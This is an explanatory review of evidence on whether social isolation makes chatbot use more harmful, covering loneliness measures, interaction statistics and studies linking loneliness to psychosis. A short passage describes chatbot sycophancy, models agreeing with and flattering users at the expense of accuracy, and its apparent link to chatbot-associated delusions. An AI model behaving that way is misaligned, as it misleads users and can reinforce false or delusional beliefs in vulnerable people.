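# Social isolation as a moderator of harm from companion and assistant chatbots

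## What it means for isolation to moderate harm

Chatbots are available at any hour and tend to agree with the person using them. Many people turn to them for company as well as for information. Clinicians and researchers worry that this use may leave some people lonelier or less well, and that it may set off delusions or make existing ones worse. Both concerns often come with the idea that people with few or unsatisfying human relationships suffer more harm than others from the same chatbot. In statistical terms, the idea is that social isolation *moderates* the harm. A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect.

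### Isolation and loneliness

Social isolation is an objective lack of social contact, whereas loneliness is the distressing sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. The World Health Organization makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025). It estimates that 1 in 6 people worldwide is lonely and that isolation, for which there are fewer data, affects up to 1 in 3 older adults and 1 in 4 adolescents. A person can experience either without the other. A retired man may see almost nobody for weeks and be content, while a student who shares a flat with four others may feel that none of them knows her.

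Researchers often measure isolation with the six-question Lubben Social Network Scale. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they feel close enough to call on for help, and how many they can talk to about private matters. They then answer the same three questions about friends. In the Japanese national survey behind *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, each answer scored from 0 ("none") to 5 ("nine or more"), so totals ran from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning larger networks. Researchers commonly treat a total below 12 as isolation. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, such a score means an average of fewer than two people for each of the six questions.

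But only two of the six questions count contacts. The other four ask how much support the person perceives, which is closer to loneliness. For this reason, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept only the two contact questions in *Trajectories of loneliness and objective social isolation*, a study of people leaving crisis mental health care in the UK. Isolation can also change over time. Of the 224 patients in their cohort with three assessments over 18 months, 13% were isolated every time, 32% at one or two assessments, and 55% never. A chatbot study that measures isolation only at the start may well have some people in the wrong group for much of the follow-up.

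Living alone is the easiest indicator to record, but a person can live alone and have frequent company, as *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection* points out. Composite indices have problems too. *Disentangling social isolation, loneliness, and later-life cognitive function for older adults* (Hale, Lorenti and Cunningham, 2025) uses an index built from a long-running US survey of people over 50. Respondents scored a point for each of several items, including having no partner, volunteering little, hearing badly and not using email. The email item is reasonable for older Americans in the 2000s, but it would be nearly useless in a study of chatbot users because almost all of them would count as connected on it.

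The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items, but large surveys often use only three, in which respondents report how often they feel left out, feel isolated from others, and lack companionship. None of the three items contains the word "lonely". Although one contains the word "isolated", it measures a feeling rather than the number of contacts a person has. The alternative is a single direct question, such as "How often do you feel lonely?"

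Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, compared a single question about loneliness with a three-item scale in 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. The single question classed 24% as lonely and the scale 23%. But the two measures classified 19% of respondents differently, and fewer than six in ten of those who were lonely by the single question were also lonely on the scale. Some of this disagreement may come from reluctance to use the word "lonely". Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, report that men score as less lonely than women when the question is direct, and that the difference disappears or reverses with indirect questions. They also found single items more reliable than critics had assumed, with reliability above 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Either measure is therefore adequate for estimating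 how common loneliness is, but a test of moderation is more demanding because it depends on putting each person in the right group.

A study of loneliness may provide little evidence about isolation, because the two are only loosely related. *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports correlations between 0.26 and 0.37 among older Swedes across five survey years from 2002 to 2021, so each variable accounts for only 7% to 14% of the variation in the other. *The impact of social isolation and perceived loneliness in older adults* reports a stronger correlation, 0.50, among older Chileans. In Chamberlain and colleagues' Canadian data, half of the people classed as lonely on both loneliness measures lived with someone, and only 11% fell in the lowest band of social contact. One reason, according to Lim and Gleeson (2014) in *Social Connectedness Across the Psychosis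 Spectrum*, is that loneliness has more to do with the quality of relationships than with their number.

Isolation and loneliness can also cause harm in different ways. Hale and colleagues modelled the effect of isolation on memory and reasoning in later life and found that only 6% of it was mediated by loneliness. So a trial that recruits lonely students does not show how chatbots affect people with nobody to talk to. The same caution applies to outcomes, since a chatbot could ease loneliness while the number of people in someone's life stays the same or shrinks.

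### Psychosis and chatbots

Psychosis is a state of impaired contact with reality. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The experience of loneliness among people with psychosis*, use the word for a group of conditions, including schizophrenia, that involve "positive" symptoms such as delusions, hallucinations and disorganised behaviour, and "negative" symptoms such as withdrawal and blunted emotion. A delusion is a belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. A hallucination is a perception without an external cause. First-episode psychosis is the first time someone meets the criteria for a psychotic disorder. Epidemiologists count first episodes to estimate incidence, the rate of new cases in a population over a period.

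Many more people have psychotic experiences, which are milder or passing versions of these symptoms without a disorder. Lim and Gleeson describe a continuum from no symptoms to lasting and distressing ones. In their own research, members of certain new religious movements reported about as much delusional thinking as patients with psychosis, but it distressed them much less. They also had more people to turn to for help and in a crisis. An unusual belief is therefore a weaker outcome than a diagnosis, and a study that measures one should not be treated as a study of the other.

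A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed or marketed for friendship, romance or role-play. An assistant chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a general-purpose tool. People confide in assistants too, so the product alone is a poor guide to how someone uses it. Companionship use means using a chatbot of either type as a friend, partner or confidant.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a common stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not.

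The popular term "AI psychosis" refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thought, and that the evidence still comes largely from the media and individual case reports. "Chatbot-associated delusions" is a more exact name because it links the delusions to heavy chatbot use without implying that either caused the other.

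### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the doctors on a psychiatric ward notice that most of their patients with chatbot-associated delusions had hardly any social contact before admission. Chatbots may be especially dangerous for isolated people, but three other explanations would also fit this observation.

Isolated people may simply use chatbots more, which would increase their exposure. They would then be overrepresented among the ward's patients even if an hour of use carried the same risk for everybody. To check this, researchers need to know how much isolated and connected people use chatbots in the general population, which they can't learn from the ward's patients alone.

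Isolation may also be harmful on its own, which statisticians call a main effect. People with few social ties could develop delusions more often than others whether or not they use chatbots, and some of them will happen to be users. A comparison with isolated people who do not use chatbots would help show whether this is happening, but case reports of chatbot harm cover only users.

The chatbot may instead have caused the isolation. Someone who talks to it until four in the morning may stop answering friends, the friends may stop calling, and the loss of contact may do the harm. Isolation is then a mediator, a variable that develops after use begins and through which use leads to harm. Isolation can both moderate and mediate harm in the same people, so it matters when researchers measure it. If they measure it only after months of heavy use, the score already includes part of the chatbot's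 effect. Early psychosis complicates the timing further because social withdrawal is one of its symptoms.

The moderation claim is that the same chatbot use does more harm to an isolated person than to a connected one. A public health framework by Diderichsen, which *School-related mediators in social inequalities in smoking* applies to teenagers, distinguishes differential exposure (some groups meet a hazard more often) from differential susceptibility (the hazard affects some groups more). The word "vulnerable" can refer to either, but they call for different remedies. If isolated people are harmed more only because they use chatbots more, cutting an hour of use helps an isolated person no more than anyone else, although isolated people have more hours to cut.

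### The interaction model

Researchers usually test for moderation with a regression model that contains a product term:

Y = a + b1(use) + b2(isolation) + b3(use × isolation)

Y measures harm, with higher values meaning worse. Use is 1 for people who use chatbots and 0 for people who do not, and isolation is 1 for isolated people and 0 for connected ones. The level of harm among connected non-users is a. The coefficient b1 is the effect of use among connected people, and b2 is the difference that isolation makes among non-users. The level of harm is a + b2 for isolated non-users and a + b1 + b2 + b3 for isolated users, so the effect of use among isolated people is b1 + b3. The coefficient b3 is how much that effect differs from the effect among connected people. If b3 is zero, use adds the same amount of harm in both groups.

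Isolation is often measured as a score rather than a yes or no. In that case, b3 is the change in the effect of use for each extra point, and b1 is the effect for someone who scores zero. The sign of b3 depends on the direction of the score. Higher Lubben scores mean more contact, so if use harms isolated people more, b3 will be negative in a model that uses the raw Lubben score and positive in one that uses a score that rises with isolation.

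The figures below are invented. They give the number of people per 1,000 who develop some harm, say a delusion, over a year.

| Invented example | Non-users | Users | Extra cases with use | Risk ratio for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected people | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Isolated people | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Whether isolation is a moderator here depends on the scale. On the ratio scale it is not, because use doubles the risk in both groups, and a model built on ratios would give an interaction of zero. Counted in cases, it is a moderator, because use adds one case per 1,000 connected people and three per 1,000 isolated people. Fitting the equation above to the table gives a = 1, b1 = 1, b2 = 2 and b3 = 2.

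Epidemiologists call the first kind of comparison multiplicative and the second additive. Many studies publish only risk ratios, but readers can still use these to find the direction of the additive interaction by calculating the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI). The RERI is the risk ratio for people with both factors, minus the ratio for each factor alone, plus 1. With connected non-users as the reference group, the example gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. As *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains, multiplying the RERI by the background risk converts it back into cases, here 2 per 1,000. Of the six cases among 1,000 isolated users, one would have occurred anyway, one comes from use alone, two from isolation alone and two from the combination.

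*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that isolation "interacts" with chatbot use therefore conveys very little until the researchers name the scale. The two scales can even lead to opposite conclusions about whom to protect first. In the tutorial's lung cancer data, asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 among non-smokers and by less than 5 among smokers, which would favor protecting non-smokers. But it added 5.6 cases per 1,000 non-smokers and 35.5 per 1,000 smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes would save many more lives.

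Public health analyses should start with the additive scale, because it shows how many cases prevention could avert. In the invented example, if the relation is causal, persuading 1,000 isolated users to stop would avert three cases, while persuading 1,000 connected users would avert one. VanderWeele and Knol warn that looking only at ratios can give false reassurance. The contraceptive pill, for example, multiplies the risk of a blood clot by a similar factor in women with and without a clotting mutation called factor V Leiden, which could suggest that carriers need no extra caution. But carriers start from roughly seven times the risk, so the pill gives them far more additional clots. Reporting ratios alone is still common. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that VanderWeele and Knol cite, 61% examined some interaction, but only one study reported an additive measure.

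Ratios tend to vary less from one study to the next than risk differences do, which may make them a better guide to how a cause operates. VanderWeele and Knol advise publishing both. The sign of the RERI gives the direction of the additive interaction in the population studied, but its size depends on the background risk there, so a larger RERI in one population than in another does not necessarily mean more cases from the combination. A group with a larger effect per person also does not necessarily account for most of the extra cases. If the invented population had more than three connected users for every isolated one, most of the extra cases would be among connected users.

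Even a solid estimate of b3 would not show whether isolation itself causes the difference in harm, because researchers can randomly assign chatbot use but not friendships. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug that works differently in people with different hair colours. The difference may be real and useful for deciding whom to treat, but dyeing someone's hair would not change the drug's effect, because hair colour only stands in for a gene. Isolation could likewise stand in for depression, poverty or an early stage of psychosis. So even if a trial correctly found that chatbots do more harm to isolated people, giving those people more company might not make chatbots safer for them.

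### Compensation and displacement

Two hypotheses about companionship use bear on the sign of b3. The social compensation hypothesis holds that chatbots supply some of what isolated people lack, such as conversation, attention or a place to confide, and that people who already have these things gain little. If Y is a loneliness score, this hypothesis predicts a negative b3, meaning that use helps isolated people more than connected people, or at least harms them less. In a strong version, use makes isolated people less lonely and connected people lonelier. Statisticians call this a crossover interaction, the only pattern that does not depend on the choice of scale.

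The social displacement hypothesis holds that the time and attention people give to chatbots come out of their human relationships. Its main prediction is that b1 should be positive, with time spent with people as the mediator. Its prediction for b3 is less clear than the usual contrast with compensation suggests. Someone with twenty hours of company a week who gives up two of them to a chatbot loses a tenth of their contact, while someone with only two hours who gives up both loses all of it. If harm increases with the share of contact lost, b3 is positive. But a person who sees nobody has no contact to displace, so b3 could also be zero or negative. A negative b3 would therefore fit compensation without ruling out displacement.

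Both hypotheses are about loneliness and well-being, and neither applies directly to delusions. An isolated person might take comfort from a chatbot but have nobody else to question a strange idea it endorsed. In that case, b3 would be negative for loneliness and positive for delusions, even with the same people and conversations.

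## Isolation and loneliness before the onset of psychosis

The evidence on whether isolation raises the risk of psychosis without chatbot use (b2 in the interaction model) comes from psychiatric epidemiology, mostly from data collected before chatbots were in common use. Studies find fairly consistently that people with psychosis had been lonelier and more isolated than other people. Whether the loneliness helped cause the psychosis is less clear, because psychosis also makes people lose friends.

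### Loneliness in early adolescence

*Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences, depression, anxiety* (Narita, DeVylder and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,171 children in the Tokyo Teen Cohort from age 10 to 16. At 12 and 14, the children answered "never", "sometimes" or "always" to the statement "I felt lonely". The researchers counted both "sometimes" and "always" as lonely, and by that measure 14.6% were lonely at 12 and 9.8% at 14. At 16, the adolescents answered seven screening questions about psychotic experiences, and the researchers counted a definite yes to any of them as a psychotic experience.

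Loneliness and its possible causes affect each other over time, which makes the comparison difficult. A lonely 12-year-old may spend more time online, for example, which may make the child lonelier at 14 and also affect the risk of psychotic experiences. A regression that adjusts for internet use at 12 removes part of the effect of the early loneliness, but one that omits it mixes the effect of internet use with that of the later loneliness.

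Narita and colleagues used the g-formula, which gets round this by simulation. They first fitted models to the real data to predict each child's circumstances at 12 from loneliness at 12 and circumstances at 10, and the outcome at 16 from everything earlier. They then simulated the whole cohort four times, with every child lonely at neither age, at 12 only, at 14 only, and at both. In each simulation, internet use and the other circumstances changed as the models predicted. The difference in average outcome between two simulations is the estimated effect of one history of loneliness compared with another. It is a causal effect only if the models are right and the researchers measured every important confounder. They adjusted for age, gender, IQ, body mass index, household income, physical punishment, living arrangement, neighbourhood cohesion, problematic internet use, and earlier loneliness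 and mental health. They had no data on genetic risk or most kinds of trauma.

Adolescents who were lonely at both 12 and 14 had 2.44 times the risk of psychotic experiences at 16 of those lonely at neither age. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.16 to 4.11. Their risk was 7.1 percentage points higher (0.8 to 14.3), which implies a risk of about 12% against 5%. Among those lonely at 12 but not at 14, the risk ratio was 0.73 (0.31 to 1.26).

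The contrast suggests that the risk fades when the loneliness does, and Narita and colleagues propose loneliness as a possible target for treatment. But both estimates are imprecise. Compared with adolescents who were never lonely, the risk for those with persistent loneliness could be anywhere from a sixth higher to four times as high, and the risk for those whose loneliness had passed could be anywhere from two-thirds lower to a quarter higher. The two intervals overlap slightly, and neither estimate compares the two lonely groups with each other.

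The average symptom scores at 16 add some detail. The figures below are differences from the never-lonely group, with 95% intervals.

| Lonely at | Psychotic experiences (scale 0 to 7) | Depressive symptoms (scale 0 to 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 only | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) | 1.74 (1.07 to 2.43) |
| 14 only | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.42) | 2.62 (1.63 to 3.57) |
| 12 and 14 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.48) | 3.62 (2.06 to 5.07) |

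Some depression remained after early loneliness had passed, but there was no measurable increase in psychotic experiences. The differences in psychotic experiences are also small. A "maybe" on the screener scores half a point, so a difference of 0.28 points is about half of one "maybe".

Adolescents who first became lonely at 14 did about as badly on psychotic experiences as those who had been lonely at both ages, so the number of lonely years seems to matter less than being lonely at 14. Narita and colleagues suggest that mid-adolescence may be a sensitive period, or that recent loneliness matters more. Loneliness at 14 may also sometimes have been an early result of psychotic experiences that had already begun. The analysis adjusts for psychotic experiences at 12 but not at 14, so it would not account for a child who grew suspicious of classmates at 13 and lost them as friends. An earlier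 cohort study that Narita and colleagues cite found that psychotic experiences at 12 predicted loneliness at 14.

### Studies of diagnosed psychosis

Psychotic disorders are rare, so a cohort of 3,000 adolescents would produce few cases. In case-control studies, researchers instead recruit people who already have the disorder and a comparison group without it, and ask both groups about their past. These studies produce an odds ratio, which is close to a risk ratio when the disorder is rare.

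In *Association between loneliness in childhood and first-episode psychosis*, Díaz-Caneja, Donaire and colleagues (2024) asked 285 patients at seven hospitals in the Madrid region, and a control group, whether they had felt lonely for more than six months before they were 12. Those who had been lonely had 2.17 times the odds of a first episode (1.40 to 3.51), after adjustment for demographic factors. When the researchers adjusted for a rating of childhood peer relationships, which they used as a measure of objective isolation, the odds ratio rose to 2.70 (1.58 to 4.62). The odds ratio was 4.74 in women (2.23 to 10.05), a strong association, but 1.17 in men (0.63 to 2.19), which is compatible with no association.

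The same data allow a rough test of whether isolation moderates the harm of loneliness. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that the odds ratio for psychosis associated with loneliness was 2.68 (1.56 to 4.60) among people who had not been isolated as children and 0.33 (0.08 to 1.45) among those who had. If isolation made loneliness more harmful, the second ratio should be larger. Its interval is too wide to support the claim that isolation made loneliness less harmful, but the results do show that the overall association doesn't depend on the people who had been isolated.

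A larger case-control study in Spain, Turkey and Serbia, *Linking prolonged childhood and adolescent loneliness to schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Andreu-Bernabeu, González-Peñas and colleagues, 2025), reports an odds ratio of 5.20 (3.85 to 7.01) for prolonged loneliness before age 12 and 7.26 (5.63 to 9.38) between 12 and 16. The association was again stronger in women (10.04) than in men (5.50). The analysis covered 1,037 patients, 1,193 of their unaffected siblings and 1,100 controls, according to a summary in *Clinical research updates* (Kyriakopoulos, Cheimaras and colleagues, 2026).

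In this study, the combination of adolescent loneliness and a genetic score in the top quarter was associated with far more risk than the sum of their separate contributions (RERI 23.46, 10.75 to 53.53). Kyriakopoulos and colleagues report that this RERI is about four times the figure previously reported for cannabis in the same cohort. They calculate that if 1% of the population develops schizophrenia, 17% of people with high genetic risk and prolonged adolescent loneliness would develop it, so most people with both factors would not. They derived the 17% figure from the same sample they used to build the model, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are.

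Both case-control studies rely on adults' memories of how they felt as children. Patients who are ill, and perhaps depressed, may remember childhood as lonelier than it was. In the three-country study, the association remained after adjustment for current depressive symptoms, but this adjustment addresses only one source of faulty recall.

UK Biobank avoids the problem because the roughly 500,000 adults it recruited across the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2010 described their social lives before anyone knew who would fall ill. In *Loneliness, Genetic Susceptibility, Brain Structure, and the Risk of Schizophrenia*, Wang and Dai (2025) followed 491,613 of them who had no diagnosis of schizophrenia at the start. Over an average of 13.3 years, 675 were diagnosed, including 3.4 per 1,000 of those who had said they often felt lonely and 0.9 per 1,000 of the rest. The hazard ratio was 3.84 (3.30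 to 4.46), meaning that new diagnoses occurred at about 3.8 times the rate in the lonely group.

The estimate fell to 1.84 (1.36 to 2.49) when Wang and Dai adjusted for age, sex, income, education, lifestyle, genetic risk, general health, and symptoms of depression and anxiety. They describe the association as stable, but the adjustment removed about 70% of the excess risk. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on the role of depression. If loneliness makes people depressed and depression contributes to schizophrenia, adjusting for depression hides part of the real effect. If depression causes both loneliness and schizophrenia, or is an early sign of schizophrenia, the adjustment is needed.

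In *Social isolation and risk of schizophrenia*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2025) examined objective isolation in the same cohort. They found 315 cases over 12.3 years, fewer than Wang and Dai because they used only hospital and death records. Isolated participants had a hazard ratio of 1.73 (1.37 to 2.18) after adjustment for demographic, socioeconomic and lifestyle factors. The same research group describes the UK Biobank isolation score in a later paper, *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Participants get one point each for living alone, for seeing friends and family less than about once a week, and for having no weekly social activity, and two points count as isolation. The score covers only contact in person, so someone who talks to a sister by video every evening could still count as isolated.

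UK Biobank is an unusual sample for studying the onset of schizophrenia. Only about 5.5% of the people invited took part, and their average age was 56, compared with 24.5 for the patients in Madrid. A first diagnosis at 60 may have different causes from one at 20, and some late diagnoses may be of earlier illnesses that doctors had not recorded.

Record linkage studies have less detailed data but much less selective samples. Hildersley, Das-Munshi and colleagues (2023), in *How is city living associated with psychosis?*, linked the records of a large mental health service in south London to the 2011 census. Their sample of 612,988 people included 16,863 with a psychotic disorder, of whom 11,169 had schizophrenia or related conditions and 5,694 had bipolar disorder or psychotic depression. They describe living alone and marital status as "highly associated" with psychosis after adjustment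 for age and sex, but give no odds ratios for either. Poverty could easily account for part of this association, since education, occupation and housing tenure also predicted psychosis. *Further evidence of a cumulative effect of social disadvantage* lists five smaller studies in which living alone was also more common among people with a first episode of psychosis.

### Withdrawal as an early symptom

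The main objection to all these studies is that the isolation may be a result of the illness. Many people go through a prodrome, a period before the first episode when early symptoms appear, including withdrawal from other people. Suppose a student begins to suspect his flatmates of talking about him and stops eating with them. A year later he has a full psychotic episode. A researcher who asks about his life before the diagnosis will find that he was isolated, even though he withdrew because of an early symptom.

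Established illness also isolates people, and more strongly. *Prevalence of loneliness and social isolation amongst individuals with severe mental disorders* (Hajek, Gyasi and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of people who were already ill. It estimates that 59% of people with a severe mental disorder are lonely (40% to 79%) and that 63% of people with schizophrenia or a related disorder are isolated (59% to 67%), though the second figure comes from two studies. It also lists reasons why illness would lead to isolation: hallucinations and low motivation make conversation difficult, stigma keeps people at home, and relatives who provide constant help can become exhausted.

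Meta-analyses of loneliness and psychotic symptoms cannot settle whether loneliness comes before psychosis. Hajek and colleagues cite one with a pooled correlation of 0.32 (0.20 to 0.44), which means that each variable accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. *Associations between constructs related to social relationships and mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, found two meta-analyses that reported moderate associations, but most of the underlying studies measured loneliness and symptoms at the same time. The only review restricted to longitudinal studies, which covered people who already had a mental health condition, found no studies of loneliness and later psychosis outcomes.

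The London linkage has the same weakness. A census records who lives in a household on one day, and Hildersley and colleagues do not say how many of their patients were already ill by then. Some will have been living alone because a marriage had ended after years of symptoms.

Isolation recorded long before a diagnosis is less likely to be an early effect of the illness. According to *Stress, Environment and Early Psychosis*, people with a first episode had about twice the odds of markers such as living alone and being single, both when they first saw a psychiatric service and up to five years before onset. Five years may still fall within a slow prodrome. In UK Biobank, the people who developed schizophrenia were diagnosed an average of 7.3 years after they answered the question about loneliness, though some were diagnosed soon afterwards. Researchers often check for reverse causation by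 excluding the first years of follow-up, as Ai and colleagues did with two years for other diseases. Wang and Dai instead count cases from the day of enrolment, and they concede that reverse causation may explain part of their result.

Loneliness before age 12 is hardest to attribute to a prodrome, because most of these patients fell ill a decade or more later. In the interviews that Lee and colleagues brought together, some people with psychosis also described isolation that began well before their diagnosis. This evidence depends on recall, a problem that Rodríguez-Cano, Lotre and colleagues (2024) partly avoided in *Loneliness in adolescence and prescription of psychotropic drugs in adulthood* by using surveys and prescription records. They asked people about loneliness during adolescence and followed them for 23 years. Those who stayed lonely from adolescence into adulthood were more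 likely to receive antipsychotics or mood stabilisers later. However, loneliness that lasts into adulthood overlaps with the usual age of onset, and the researchers accept that early symptoms may have increased it.

Loneliness that clearly precedes psychosis may still not cause it. A child who will develop schizophrenia at 25 may already struggle to understand other children at 8, and the same underlying difference could produce both the loneliness and the illness. In the three-country study, controls with a high genetic risk of schizophrenia were no lonelier than other controls, which counts against a simple genetic explanation. But loneliness was also linked, more weakly, with being the healthy sibling of a patient. Something that siblings share, whether genes or a difficult home, probably explains part of the association.

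### Genetic evidence on direction

Mendelian randomisation uses genes to try to separate cause from consequence. People receive their genetic variants almost at random at conception, and later illness cannot change them. Some variants are slightly more common among people who report being lonely. If loneliness causes schizophrenia, these variants should also be more common among people with schizophrenia, and those with the largest effect on loneliness should have the largest effect on the illness. Researchers divide each variant's effect on schizophrenia by its effect on loneliness, then average the ratios. They can also run the analysis in reverse, starting from variants linked to schizophrenia.

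The method assumes that the variants predict loneliness, that they are not tied to confounders such as ancestry or the family environment, and that they affect schizophrenia only through loneliness. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because variants that affect the brain often influence several traits, an effect called pleiotropy. A variant might, for instance, make people slightly suspicious, and the suspicion might lead to both loneliness and schizophrenia. The variant would then look like a gene for loneliness, and the problem of reverse causation would return.

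Andreu-Bernabeu, Díaz-Caneja and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic contribution to the relationship of loneliness and social isolation with schizophrenia*, used genetic data to test whether loneliness and isolation affect schizophrenia and whether schizophrenia affects them. The data on loneliness and isolation came from UK Biobank, and the data on schizophrenia came from a consortium with 35,476 cases. The researchers found evidence of effects in both directions. Their preferred estimate was 1.37 (standard error 0.40) for the effect of a combined measure of loneliness and isolation on schizophrenia, and 0.015 (0.005) for the reverse. They conclude that the first effect is larger, but the two estimates are in different units, so the difference between them is weak evidence about which direction matters more.

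Their results for the separate parts of the combined measure are more informative. Loneliness appeared to raise the risk of schizophrenia, and being able to confide in someone appeared to lower it. Neither the frequency of visits from friends and family nor the number of people in the household had a clear effect, although genetic risk of schizophrenia appeared to reduce household size. On this evidence, loneliness and the lack of a confidant contribute to schizophrenia, while living alone is more of a consequence.

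These results warrant caution because estimates from the individual variants differed by more than chance would explain, which suggests that some variants work through other routes. Most of the statistical methods that tolerate a few bad variants still gave a positive effect. One gave an estimate of −1.11, but its standard error of 2.36 is too large to rule out much. The genetic effect is also small. In a separate Spanish sample, a person's genetic score for loneliness and isolation accounted for 0.56% of the variation in schizophrenia risk.

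Using the same method, Wu and colleagues report that social contact protects against schizophrenia. People with a genetic tendency to take part in "other group activities" had about half the odds of the disorder (odds ratio 0.49, interval 0.31 to 0.77). In UK Biobank, this option covers group activities other than sports clubs, pubs and social clubs, religious groups and adult education, so it is a narrow basis for a claim about isolation in general. Ai and colleagues later built a broader genetic measure of isolation and tested whether isolation caused nine other conditions, including depression and anxiety. They found little evidence that it caused any of them, though they warn that their 13 genetic variants may be too weak to detect a real effect.

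Social isolation and psychosis therefore probably influence each other, and the case for loneliness as a cause is stronger than the case for a simple lack of contact. Chatbot research also has difficulty separating cause from effect. If someone was isolated for the three months before a chatbot-associated delusion appeared, the isolation may have made them vulnerable, or it may have been the first symptom of an illness that had already begun. A record of their social life from several years earlier would be much better evidence.

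### Loneliness, paranoia and trust

Paranoia, the exaggerated belief that other people mean harm, is the symptom most obviously connected to loneliness. *An idiographic network approach to modeling daily loneliness and paranoia in psychosis* describes two ways loneliness might lead to paranoia. Lonely people may feel unsafe and become more alert to threats. They also have less of the ordinary contact that would correct a suspicious thought or distract them from it. Paranoia then gives them a reason to avoid people, which makes them lonelier.

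*Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* (Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in behaviour. In the study, 29 people with a psychotic disorder and 25 without one played an investment game. In each of 20 rounds, the participant received £10 and decided how much to send to a partner. The game tripled that sum, and the partner returned part of it. Participants believed they were playing three different people over the internet, but a program controlled all three partners. It became slightly more generous when the participant sent more and slightly less generous when the participant sent less. It never returned less than the participant had sent, so participants never lost money by trusting it. For one week, participants also reported on a phone, up to ten times a day, how lonely, suspicious and unsafe they felt.

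Loneliness and paranoia were strongly correlated. Participants who scored higher on either cut their investments more sharply when a partner became less generous, and lonelier participants sent less even to partners who had repaid them well. Bellucci and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model that separates what participants expect a partner to return from how willing they are to act on that expectation. Lonelier and more paranoid participants were less willing to act on it, so they could expect a fair return and still send less. The pattern appeared in people with and without psychosis. Participants who lived alone also sent less money, though that estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

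The study tested trust experimentally but did not assign loneliness at random, and its sample of 54 people was small. Its result also seems to conflict with earlier studies that Bellucci and colleagues cite, in which lonelier people trusted strangers more in anonymous, one-time encounters. Both findings may hold if lonely people are ready to trust somebody new but withdraw quickly once the relationship has a history.

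Larger surveys suggest that the duration of loneliness matters for paranoia too. In *Temporal patterns of loneliness and their associations with mental health outcomes*, Misiak, Liśkiewicz and Samochowiec (2025) questioned 3,275 Polish adults twice, six to seven months apart. People who were lonely both times had higher odds of paranoid thinking than people who were lonely once or never. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for social network size, so a shortage of contacts does not explain them. But the questionnaire's cut-off was low enough to class 58% of the sample as lonely both times. Because the definition of lasting loneliness uses both surveys, the comparison also cannot show whether the loneliness or the paranoia came first.

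Researchers have tracked people from hour to hour or from one survey to the next to learn whether loneliness or psychotic symptoms come first, with mixed success. *An idiographic network approach* reports that several such studies looked for influence in both directions and did not find it consistently, and that the pattern varies considerably between people. The mechanism is also uncertain. *Cognitive processes and pathways between social isolation, loneliness, and paranoia* tested whether biased thinking, such as a habit of seeing threats, links loneliness to paranoia in the general population, and found that it was not critical to the connection. Stress may also be a link, since loneliness is stressful and people prone to psychosis react more strongly than others to minor daily stresses.

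## Migration, minority status and explanations of social risk

A person can have a close family and many friends and still belong to a group that most people nearby treat as outsiders. Psychosis is much more common in some of these groups than in the majority, and isolation does not seem to fully explain the difference. Some of the risk that appears to come from having few contacts may therefore come from low social status.

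### Minorities and cities

In *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017) counted first episodes of psychosis in 17 areas of England, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Brazil. Researchers kept in regular contact with mental health services in each area for one to four years and recorded everyone aged 18 to 64 who came to the services with a first episode. They found 2,774 cases, or 21.4 per 100,000 people a year. After adjustment for age, sex and minority status, the rate still varied almost eightfold, from 6.0 in Santiago in Spain to 46.1 in Paris.

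Ethnic minorities had 1.59 times the incidence of the majority (95% interval 1.46 to 1.72), after adjustment for age, sex and the share of owner-occupied homes in the area. Before adjustment, there were about 37 new cases per 100,000 a year among minorities and 17 among the majority. This gap is wider than the adjusted one, partly because many minority residents live in places with high rates overall, such as southeast London. The study had no data on cannabis use, childhood trauma or family history of psychosis.

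The adjusted ratio for population density was 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) for each additional 1,000 people per square kilometre. The areas ranged from 11 people per square kilometre in Cuenca to 33,260 in Paris. Compounded over that range, the ratio is about 1.4, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.9. The result is therefore compatible with no urban effect or a substantial one, and the 1.01 is not directly comparable with the 1.59.

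The difference is clearer in studies that compare the most urban childhood homes with the most rural. *Urbanicity and psychotic disorders* (Pignon, Szöke and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled odds ratio of 2.37 (2.01 to 2.82) from four studies in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, as a survey of 215,682 adults in 42 low- and middle-income countries found no association between city living and psychosis (0.89, 0.76 to 1.06), although it counted existing cases rather than new ones. In a Swedish study of 2.4 million people, the association disappeared when researchers adjusted for psychosis in siblings, so families with a higher risk may be more likely to live in cities. Pignon and colleagues regard city living as a marker for other risk factors rather than a cause in itself.

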